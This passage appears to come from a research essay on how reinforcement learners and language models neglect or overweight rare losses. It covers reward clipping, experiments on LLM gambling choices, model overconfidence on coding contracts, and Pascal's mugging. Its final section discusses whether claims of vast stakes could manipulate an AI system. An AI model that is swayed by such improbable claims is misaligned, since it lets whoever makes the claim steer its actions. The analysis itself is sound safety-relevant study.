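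A step size that is small enough for one gamble can be too large for another. An example is the version with a loss of 1,100 at probability 0.001, which has almost the same mean. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $Q = 1$, a loss lowers $Q$ to about −0.1. It then takes only 97 gains to bring $Q$ back above zero, while the next loss is on average 1,000 rounds away. In the long run this learner gambles about half the time. To weigh the loss properly, it would need a step size small enough to average over many such losses.

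A small step size gives a learner a long memory but makes it slow to correct its estimates. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and a starting value of $Q = 1$, a learner needs about 2,400 rounds of the first gamble before its estimate falls to zero on average. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) discuss this trade-off for an update of the same form in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. A step size of $1/t$ in round $t$ gives the plain average of all rewards so far, whereas a constant step size favours recent data, which is appropriate when conditions change. Conditions often change in reinforcement learning because the rewards that follow an action depend on the agent's later actions, which change as it learns.

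Some current methods for language models instead have the model write several answers to the same prompt, then compare each answer's reward with the group's average. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the arithmetic for rewards of 0 and 1. In a group of eight with one failure, each success gets a push of +1/8, and by the same subtraction the failure gets −7/8. If all eight answers succeed, every push is zero, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes removing such groups from training. Groups with only successes therefore can't cancel an earlier failure the way four gains did above. Training on other prompts still might, because it changes the same weights.

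### When a loss of 10 counts as a loss of 1

Even a learner with a perfect memory will prefer the losing gamble if training misreports the loss. Suppose engineers limit all rewards to between −1 and 1. The gain of 1 is unaffected, but the loss of 10 becomes a loss of 1, and the gamble's mean changes from −0.1 to

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

The learner now prefers the gamble to a sure 0, and more data only makes it more certain. The result would be the same even if the true loss were 10 million.

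This resembles human neglect of rare losses, but it happens because the learner ignores the size of outcomes, however rare or common they are. One of the six Haifa problems offers a choice between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4. With limited rewards, 3 and 4 both count as 1, so a learner would take the sure 3, which only 12% of the experience group did. The learner would agree with the majority of the experience group in four of the six problems, and with the majority of those who had read the odds in the other two (Problems 1 and 4).

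Engineers introduced such limits for practical reasons. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1 during training, so that a single learning rate would suit games with very different scores, and acknowledged that the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the practice as standard in DQN, the algorithm that grew out of this work, and notes that it teaches an agent to maximize how often good things happen rather than how much they are worth. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a ghost worth up to 1,600 points counted the same as a pellet. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the limit with a method that adjusts to the scale of the rewards, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. Later systems, such as the one in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*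 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), also avoid cutting off large values. In language-model training, an automatic checker now commonly gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there is no large loss to limit, and a catastrophic mistake gets the same 0 as a harmless one.

Methods that keep large values can still shrink them. Hafner and colleagues compress numbers with a function close to a logarithm, which turns the gain of 1 into 0.69 and the loss of 10 into −2.40. A network that learned the average of the compressed payoffs and then reversed the compression would value the gamble at about +0.47. For rewards and returns, which can vary by chance, Hafner and colleagues therefore have the network predict a probability for each of many possible values and use the probabilities to compute a weighted average. In principle, this recovers the true average of −0.1.

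Comparing answers within a group raises a similar problem. Suppose four of a model's eight answers take the gamble and four take a sure 0. If training only subtracts the group's average reward, the adjusted rewards of the four gambling answers add up to −0.2 on average, so the model slowly learns to avoid the gamble. Some methods also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the total to about +2 and favors the gamble. In the 66% of groups with no loss, the rewards vary little, so the division enlarges the small benefit of gambling. When there is a loss, the rewards vary a lot, so the division shrinks the loss.

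*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) warns that this division can erase real differences in size between graded rewards, but considers the method often reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards. *Olmo 3* omits the division because it gives too much influence to very easy or very hard questions.

### Similar choices from different causes

All this supports a serious objection to using people as a model for trained agents. A student in Haifa clicked about fifteen times, remembered some of what she saw, and chose. A network may go through hundreds of thousands of episodes, each slightly adjusting weights that it uses for everything else, and engineers may have rescaled its rewards. Even if the network then neglected a rare loss as the student did, it might have done so for a different reason.

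Taking the losing gamble reveals little about how the choice was made. Horowitz and Plonsky's human players usually took it, as would someone who recalled three random outcomes or a learner with a step size of 0.3. A network with limited rewards would also take it, and a language model that had copied people's choices might too.

The causes need different remedies. More episodes help if the disaster never occurred in training, but not if the network's rewards were limited. A smaller step size lengthens a short memory but has no effect on copied answers. The causes also lead to different predictions for disasters rarer or larger than anyone has tested, so a network that matches people on a 10% chance of loss could differ from them completely on a one-in-a-million chance.

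Researchers could find out which cause is responsible by training the same network several times and changing one thing each time, such as the number of episodes, the step size, the treatment of rewards or the human text. They can't do this with people. Without such experiments, the human evidence is a reason to look for neglect of rare disasters in trained agents but a poor guide to its size. The human evidence still applies when the neglect comes from never encountering the disaster, because the probability of missing a one-in-a-million event in 100,000 independent trials is the same for a person and a network.

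## What language models do with described and experienced gambles

Horowitz and Plonsky compared language models with people in an experiment that offered a losing gamble. The people took the gamble in 71% of their choices, and the models took it even more often. But a model can take a losing gamble for many reasons, so the researchers also examined how each choice depended on the outcomes just before it. They found that the models and the people chose in very different ways.

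### A hundred choices with feedback

The experiment used two small, inexpensive models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each session, a model chose between options A and B 100 times and had to answer each time with a single letter. The instructions didn't give the odds, but after every choice the model read what both options had paid.

Horowitz and Plonsky showed the models their earlier choices and payoffs in two ways. In the chat version, these stayed in the conversation. In the full-history version, every new prompt also contained a numbered list of all earlier rounds. Each model played each of four problems in 40 separate sessions per version, and 110 people played the same problems. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to B, which on average pays slightly less than A in the first problem and more in the other three.

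| Option A | Option B | Gemini, full history | Gemini, chat | GPT, full history | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 1 at 0.9, otherwise −10 | 74 | 85 | 90 | 82 | 71 |
| Sure 0 | −1 at 0.9, otherwise 10 | 16 | 14 | 33 | 49 | 28 |
| 6 at 0.5 | 8 at 0.5, in the same rounds as A | 96 | 67 | 77 | 59 | 91 |
| 6 at 0.5 | 9 at 0.5, in the rounds when A pays 0 | 61 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 65 |

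The models took the losing gamble in 74% to 90% of their choices. Even with perfect memory, they would still sometimes have chosen it. After 100 rounds, the gamble's average payoff is still positive with probability 0.45, because nine or fewer losses leave the total above zero. But the models gambled far more often than that, and their gambling fell little, if at all, over the 100 rounds.

### Following the last outcome

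Horowitz and Plonsky compared every choice with the predictions of three simple rules. The last-outcome rule picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. The averaging rule picks the option with the higher average payoff so far. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps the current option after a positive payoff and otherwise switches.

Frequent agreement with the last-outcome rule proves little by itself. The losing gamble pays 1 in nine rounds out of ten, so the rule usually favours it, and anyone who usually gambles will usually agree with the rule. If an agent gambles with probability $q$ whatever happened in the previous round, its choices agree with the rule with probability

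$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$$

For people, $q$ was 0.71, which gives 67%. Their choices agreed with the rule exactly that often, so the agreement is no evidence that they followed it.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how often each agent gambled right after a loss. Call this probability $l$. An agent agrees with the rule when it gambles after a gain or plays safe after a loss, so its total agreement is

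$$m = (q - 0.1l) + 0.1(1-l), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad l = \frac{q + 0.1 - m}{0.2}$$

| Agent | Took the gamble | Agreed with the last-outcome rule | Agreement expected by chance | Gambled right after a loss (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, full history | 74% | 81% | 69% | 15% |
| Gemini, chat | 85% | 94% | 78% | 5% |
| GPT, full history | 90% | 98% | 82% | 10% |
| GPT, chat | 82% | 91% | 76% | 5% |
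| People | 71% | 67% | 67% | 70% |

Rounding in the published percentages could move the estimates in the last column by about five points, which is small compared with the difference between the models and people. Horowitz and Plonsky's plots show the same thing. The models almost stopped gambling in the round after a loss, then returned to nearly their usual rate one round later. Unlike people, the models did not show a peak in gambling three rounds after a loss or a tendency to switch after a surprise.

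The average rates could not have shown this, because an agent that recalled one past round at random would also take the gamble 90% of the time. But a loss in the previous round would hardly affect that agent's next choice. Both agents underweight the rare loss on average, and only the order of their choices distinguishes them.

The last problem in the first table is an even clearer case. One option pays exactly when the other doesn't, so the last-outcome rule picks each option about half the time. In the chat versions, both models followed the rule in 100% of choices, compared with 58% for people, so the models chose the better option only half the time.

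In the chat version of the second problem, GPT-4o mini apparently switched back and forth between the options rather than giving the rare gain its proper weight. It took the gamble 49% of the time, which is much closer to what correct weighting would produce than the other figures are, but 92% of its choices agreed with win-stay, lose-shift. That rule does not count a payoff of 0 as a win, so an agent following it leaves the sure 0 every time and leaves the gamble whenever the gamble pays −1. Such an agent mostly alternates between the two options and takes the gamble 1/1.9, or 53%, of the time.

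The models did not average past payoffs even when every prompt listed all of them. GPT-4o mini's choices in the first problem agreed with the averaging rule only 56% of the time. Gemini learned more from the list and came to prefer the better option in the last two problems.

Following the last outcome is a particularly bad habit when a gamble carries a small chance of a large disaster. If a gamble usually pays a little and causes a disaster once in 1,000 rounds, an agent with this habit avoids the gamble for one round after the disaster and then goes back to it, however large the disaster was.

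These results are now old, since both models date from 2024. Horowitz and Plonsky chose the models partly for their low cost. The models had to answer with one letter, which left them no room to calculate before choosing. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the habit comes from training to predict the next word, since the latest sentences in a conversation usually matter most, but they did not test this. They recommend repeating the tests as models improve.

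### Stated odds and lists of payoffs

Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, including larger and newer ones such as GPT-5.1, and 360 people in the United States. The models made one-off choices between three pairs of gambles:

- 100 with probability 0.33, or 96 with probability 0.34
- 5,000 with probability 0.8, or 3,500 for sure
- 7 with probability 0.1, or 4 with probability 0.2

Each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses. The models read either the odds or a history of payoffs drawn from those odds. Each version of each pair had four histories of 20 payoffs and four of 100. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and whether the models had to give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical argument. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

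The commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) correlated with those of an expected-value maximizer at 0.86 to 1. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlations were below 0.5. Changing the order of the options, or whether they were worded as gains or losses, often changed the conversational models' answers but had little effect on the reasoning models' answers.

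Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a commercial model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of the expected-value maximizer, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people are known not to maximize expected value.

When histories replaced the stated odds, all seven commercial models became less like the expected-value maximizer and more like people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more, and the conversational models changed a great deal. People, by contrast, came closer to maximizing expected value, which accounts for part of the models' increased resemblance to them.

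This division is less clear among open models, whose weights anyone can download. Open reasoning models stayed closer to expected value than open conversational ones, but most of them chose very differently when they read payoff histories instead of stated odds. The larger ones, with 30 or 32 billion parameters, ended up closer to expected value than those with 7 billion. Training a model to reason therefore does not guarantee that it treats a list of payoffs like a statement of the odds.

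Limited reading capacity is an unlikely explanation, because even 100 payoffs are a tiny part of the text these models can handle. Many models also came closer to maximizing expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20. Longer histories allow more accurate estimates of the odds, but not always accurate enough to identify the better option. In the first pair, the expected values are 33 and 32.64, and even with 100 independent payoffs from each gamble, the worse option has the higher average nearly half the time.

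The experiment provides little evidence about rare disasters, since its rarest outcome had a probability of 0.1. A list of 20 payoffs omits such an outcome only 12% of the time, and a list of 100 almost never does.

### The fitted weights

Ge and colleagues summarized each model's choices with four numbers. The exponent $\sigma$ says how the value of an amount grows with its size, with 1 meaning face value. The parameter $\gamma$ determines the decision weights through Tversky and Kahneman's function, so a value below 1 means overweighting of small probabilities and a value above 1 means underweighting. The last two numbers, $\beta$ for gains and $\beta$ for losses, measure how consistently the model picks the option it values more. If the options are worth $U_A$ and $U_B$, the probability of choosing A is

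$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(U_A - U_B)}}$$

Choices are random when $\beta = 0$, and the fitting procedure allowed values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1,000. The table lists $\beta$ for gains first, then losses.

| Agent | γ, odds | γ, histories | σ, odds | σ, histories | β, odds | β, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial reasoning models** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 |
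| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 |
| **Commercial conversational models** | | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 221 / 244 | 4.81 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 27 / 42 | 2.61 / 14 |
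| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.53 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |
| **Open reasoning models** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.16 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 235 |
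| **Open conversational models** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 48 | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| **People** | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 |

The commercial models do not treat histories as people are supposed to treat experience, which would raise $\gamma$ above 1. When reading histories, the three reasoning models have values of 0.99 to 1.00, which means almost no distortion, and three of the four conversational models have values between 0.72 and 0.82, which means they overweight rare outcomes.

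The mismatch with people is smaller than it sounds, because researchers dispute whether people underweight rare events they have seen at their true rate. The people in this experiment may have overweighted or underweighted small probabilities, since their fitted $\gamma$ for histories was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.77.

The overweighting by conversational models also depends on which version of the formula is fitted. Ge and colleagues fitted a second version, which has a separate parameter for dislike of losses and a single $\beta$. It changes DeepSeek-Chat's $\gamma$ for histories from 0.72 to 2.51, which lowers the decision weight of a 10% chance from 16% to 0.3%. The same choices are therefore interpreted as strong overweighting under the first version and strong underweighting under the second. Claude Haiku 4.5's $\gamma$ rises from 0.98 to 2.10. The second version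 also matches both models' choices somewhat better, raising the correlation from 0.45 to 0.59 for DeepSeek-Chat and from 0.55 to 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the commercial conversational models, only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overweight small probabilities in both versions.

The values for stated odds have a different problem. GPT-5.1's $\gamma$ of 0.81 lies outside its 95% confidence interval (1.14 to 1.22), seemingly because three pairs of gambles cannot distinguish overweighting from underweighting when a model always picks the option with the higher expected value. The next table shows the value of the first option in each pair divided by the value of the second, for three combinations of $\sigma$ and $\gamma$. A ratio above 1 means the first option is better.

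| σ and γ | 100 at 0.33 against 96 at 0.34 | 5,000 at 0.8 against a sure 3,500 | 7 at 0.1 against 4 at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (expected value) | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 0.87 and 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.96 |
| 1.33 and 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

All three combinations favour the first option in the first two pairs and the second option in the last. The second combination is the fit for GPT-5.1, and the third is the fit for both Olmo-3 Think models. These models may all simply be choosing the higher expected value, even though the fitted values can look like overweighting of small probabilities in GPT-5.1 and underweighting in Olmo-3 Think.

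Ge and colleagues warn that the parameters can be hard to estimate precisely and sometimes end up at the limits of the allowed range, so they recommend relying on broad comparisons rather than exact values. They also acknowledge that they pooled histories of 20 and 100 payoffs, although the two lengths can produce noticeably different behaviour, and that three pairs are too few to work out how the factors interact.

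The drop in consistency is a more robust result than any of the weights. With histories, DeepSeek-Chat's $\beta$ for gains fell from 181 to 11 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 221 to 4.81. Noisier choice may account for much of the apparent shift towards human behaviour, because an agent that chooses more randomly will resemble an expected-value maximizer less, even if it weights rare events correctly.

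### Mathematical training

To look for the source of the split, Ge and colleagues compared three open conversational models with reasoning versions from the same families. With stated odds, the reasoning version was always closer to expected value and more consistent. The average squared error of the fitted formula also fell, from 0.030 to 0.001 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.041 to 0.004 for Qwen3-30B and from 0.041 to 0.001 for Olmo-3-7B. They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

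This is plausible, but Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample. Its developers built the conversational version from a reasoning version that they had already trained on worked examples. The reasoning version chose almost exactly as its fitted formula predicted, with a correlation of 1.00. After training on conversational examples, the correlation was 0.80 and $\beta$ for gains was 309 instead of 1,000. So a model can have had mathematical training and still choose like a conversational model. The difference may depend on whether the model works through the numbers before it answers, but this comparison cannot separate that from what the model learned in training.

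Later stages of training made no consistent difference. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, training on pairs of better and worse answers improved the fit for histories, raising the correlation from 0.61 to 0.96, but in the 32-billion-parameter model the correlation was already 0.95 before that stage.

Asking for an explanation had less effect than one might expect. A one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models' choices closer to expected value, but a mathematical explanation often helped less. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training may write more without calculating better.

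### Learning from success and failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gave models feedback on their own choices rather than a history of someone else's. The study offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Before deciding, the model estimated its chance of success. If it accepted, it had to write the code and was then told whether the code worked.

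The models faced 512 sequences of contracts, built from 271 tasks that all of the original models could solve and 193 that none could. Each contract was equally likely to be solvable or not, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that could predict its failures would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

Every model was overconfident at the start and remained so after repeated failures, but some became much more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. They improved mainly by declining more contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

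Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions based on estimates that were too high. Their evidence is that each model tended to accept a contract when its estimate exceeded some threshold. If a model with wealth $w$ is indifferent at an estimate of $p$, its utilities satisfy

$$p\,[u(w+1) - u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w) - u(w-1)]$$

A threshold of 70%, for example, means losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7/0.3). All the models were cautious in this sense, so a small drop in confidence could lead them to decline many more contracts.

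But the test is weaker than it appears. The equation guarantees that utility increases with wealth for any threshold between 0 and 1, although Barkan and colleagues count this increase as a sign of rationality. The models also wrote each estimate just before the decision, in the same reply, so they may have chosen to match that number. They may not use any such number when nobody asks for one.

The instructions also told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore measures how well models learn from failures after being told what those failures mean. Failure was also not rare, because half the contracts were beyond the models' ability. A model could respond well to frequent small losses and still neglect a loss that happens once in 1,000 tasks.

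More experience within a single task did not reliably help either. Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks and asked for a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Some agents write short lessons after each task and read them before the next one, which turns experience into description. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether chance outcomes distort these lessons.

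The experiment used 256 invented work tasks, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A model read about a previous run in which an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed. It then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model chose a tool after seeing the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and the lesson.

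One more failure should hardly matter here. In an example task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

In October 2026 tests of eleven models, fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after the better one had failed by chance and the model had written a lesson about it. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time. The same lesson had almost no effect if the previous run had succeeded, so the increase required both the lesson and the reported failure.

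Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In half the tasks, the record did not state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have meant that the tool had broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and 4 points in the tasks where the record ruled this out, and only the 4-point effect is clearly a mistake.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions that measured this effect. The next table shows how often the six most affected models chose it after a chance failure, and the results of two attempts to improve the lessons. The first added a reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. The second used the same instructions after success and failure, and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change.

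| Model | Ordinary lesson | Lesson with reminder | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

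Lucky successes had little effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Failures may have had more effect because the memory system then instructs models to consider what went wrong and how to recover, which suggests that something should change. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation.

The better tool failed with a probability between 0.07 and 0.20, so its failures were rare events by the usual standard of the human studies. When these models overreacted, they gave a rare bad outcome too much influence rather than too little. With the irrelevant note, fresh sessions almost always chose the better tool again even though they had the information that it had just failed, in contrast to Horowitz and Plonsky's 2024 models. But the fresh sessions also had a complete summary of the tool's record, which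 the 2024 models had to work out for themselves.

The study fixed its methods and analysis in advance and published its data, which makes it easier to check. But it has a single author, language models did much of the work, and no outside researcher had reviewed it. It also tested each lesson only once, immediately after the failure. An agent that keeps such a lesson for months might continue to avoid a good tool, or it might learn enough other lessons to correct the mistake.

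### Outcomes stored in a model's weights

In all of these experiments, the model read the outcomes, or a lesson about them, in text before choosing. None trained a model on the payoffs of gambles and then tested it without a record of those payoffs, so they provide little evidence about habits that models learn from rewards in training.

Some training experiments are related to this question but don't answer it. The reasoning versions of open models chose differently from the conversational versions because training had changed their weights, but that training did not consist of wins and losses from these gambles. Binz and Schulz's fitted model was trained to predict people's choices, which favoured copying human errors whether or not they led to better outcomes. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to have particular behavioural traits and tested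 whether the models could describe them, but a trained trait is also different from a habit that developed because it led to better outcomes.

A direct test would use rewards to train a model on thousands of separate choices between two options with meaningless names, without showing it any earlier payoffs. A second copy would read the odds instead. If one option carried a loss with probability 0.001, a model that chose it 10,000 times in training would incur the loss about ten times. Researchers could then check whether the model still chose as if the loss did not exist.

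A model might report a probability correctly and still ignore it when choosing, so training it on flips of a biased coin and asking for the chance of heads would be simpler but insufficient. The test would have to include gambles whose best option depends on the rare outcome, and vary both the size and the probability of the loss.

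## Whether claims about vast stakes would move such agents

Someone who wants an AI system to do something can tell it that millions of lives depend on its answer. The claim is easy to make, and the system usually hasn't experienced any outcomes it could check the claim against. If trained agents respond to such claims as people respond to odds they read about, even a very improbable claim might sway them, with Pascal's mugging as the extreme case.

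### The wallet and the promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). It imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people if refused. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. $3\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is already 7,625,597,484,987, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below.

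Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that follows its calculations, for example one that assigns probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. If a mugger threatens a number of lives written in Knuth's up-arrow notation, adding an arrow barely lengthens the program but makes the number incomparably larger, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Such an AI would pay the mugger, even though a person would laugh at the threat.

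Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of that. The mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times, but Pascal answers that he is now much less likely to see the money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise he might make, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected return of

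$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100 \text{ days}$$

At first, Pascal lowers his probability estimate each time the mugger promises more, so the mugger fails to persuade him. He hands over his wallet only after he states a probability before hearing the promise, which may have been a mistake.

The trick also depends on Pascal's utility having no upper limit. If nothing could be worth more than a billion happy days to him, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward would be worth at most a ten-millionth of a happy day. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) rejects the calculation itself and argues that some probabilities are too small to count because they violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory.

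*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) proposes a rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney shows that if an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world will contain regardless of its choice, this rule reproduces much of ordinary expected-value reasoning. But it doesn't require the agent to accept an option whose advantage depends on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff.

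These repairs are for agents that calculate expected value. An agent that relies on learned heuristics may never multiply a probability by a stake, so it may not have the problem the repairs address.

### An argument from the human evidence

The description–experience gap suggests that it might. The argument has four premises:

1. People give rare outcomes they read about more weight than the probabilities warrant.
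2. This overweighting continues at probabilities far below any that experimenters have tested.
3. Trained agents weight described outcomes as people do.
4. A claim about a vast stake affects a listener in the same way as a described gamble.

If all four are true, a vast stake will influence a trained agent more than the stake's probability justifies, whether or not the agent calculates anything.

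The evidence for the first premise is decent but uneven, even for 1% chances. Extrapolating from 1% to the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion is a larger difficulty.

### How fast the weight must grow

Tversky and Kahneman's formula makes it possible to work out what would have to be true. They assumed that an amount $x$ is worth $x^{\alpha}$ to a person, and the median student had $\alpha = 0.88$. When $p$ is small, their weighting function is very close to $p^{\gamma}$. A small chance $p$ of a prize $X$ is therefore worth about

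$$V \approx p^{\gamma} X^{\alpha}$$

Now let the prize grow as the probability shrinks, so that the expected value $pX$ stays at some constant $E$. Substituting $X = E/p$ gives

$$V \approx E^{\alpha}\, p^{\gamma - \alpha}$$

As the probability $p$ approaches zero, the value grows without limit if $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$, because the exponent of $p$ is then negative. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\alpha$, the value shrinks to zero.

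The median student had $\gamma = 0.61$ for gains, well below 0.88. To express the value in money, we can look for the sure amount $c$ that is worth the same as the gamble, which is $c = X p^{\gamma/\alpha}$. For a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000,

$$c = 10^6 \times (10^{-6})^{0.61/0.88} \approx 69$$

The expected value is 1, so someone who followed the formula would overpay by a factor of 69. Threats also work, but less well: with $\gamma = 0.69$ for losses and the same $\alpha$, the person would pay about 20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000.

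For a mugging to work, overweighting has to get stronger as probabilities fall, and fast enough to more than offset the fact that the value of money rises more slowly than the amount. Suppose instead that people gave every probability below 1% a weight of 5.5 times its true size, which is what the formula gives at 1%. They would overweight every rare outcome, but if the expected value stayed the same, they would still pay less and less for a gamble as its prize grew and its probability fell.

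Whether it does depends on the formula. Another popular weighting function, due to Drazen Prelec, is

$$w(p) = \exp\left[-(-\ln p)^{\eta}\right]$$

With $\eta = 0.65$, the weighting function gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.179, close to the 0.186 from Tversky and Kahneman's function. But for any $\eta$ below 1 and any positive $\alpha$, gambles with the same expected value eventually become worth more and more as the chance of winning shrinks. The table shows the sure amount that would be worth the same as each gamble under each weighting. Every gamble has an expected value of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.88 throughout.

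| Chance | Prize | Tversky and Kahneman | Prelec | Always 5.5 times the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 17 | 81 | 2.0 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 69 | 1,900 | 1.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 580 | 290,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 4,800 | 54 million | 0.2 |

The three would be hard to distinguish in an experiment with a 1% chance, but at a chance of one in a trillion they differ by a factor of several hundred million.

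The condition on $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ first came up in work on the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If people valued money with $\alpha = 0.88$ and took the probabilities at face value, the gamble would be worth about $16 to them, a believable price. Adding probability weights with $\gamma = 0.61$ makes the value infinite again, because each further flip then contributes about 1.2 times as much as the one before.

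Pavlo Blavatskyy showed in 2005 that prospect theory can explain the St. Petersburg paradox only if the exponent for money is smaller than the exponent for probability, the reverse of the usual estimates. Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang showed in 2006 that the usual estimates can give infinite value even to a gamble whose expected value is finite. For example, if the St. Petersburg prizes are changed to 1.8, 1.8², 1.8³ and so on, the expected value is only 9, but the formula still makes the gamble worth more than any sum of money. Rieger and Wang proposed a different weighting function to avoid this.

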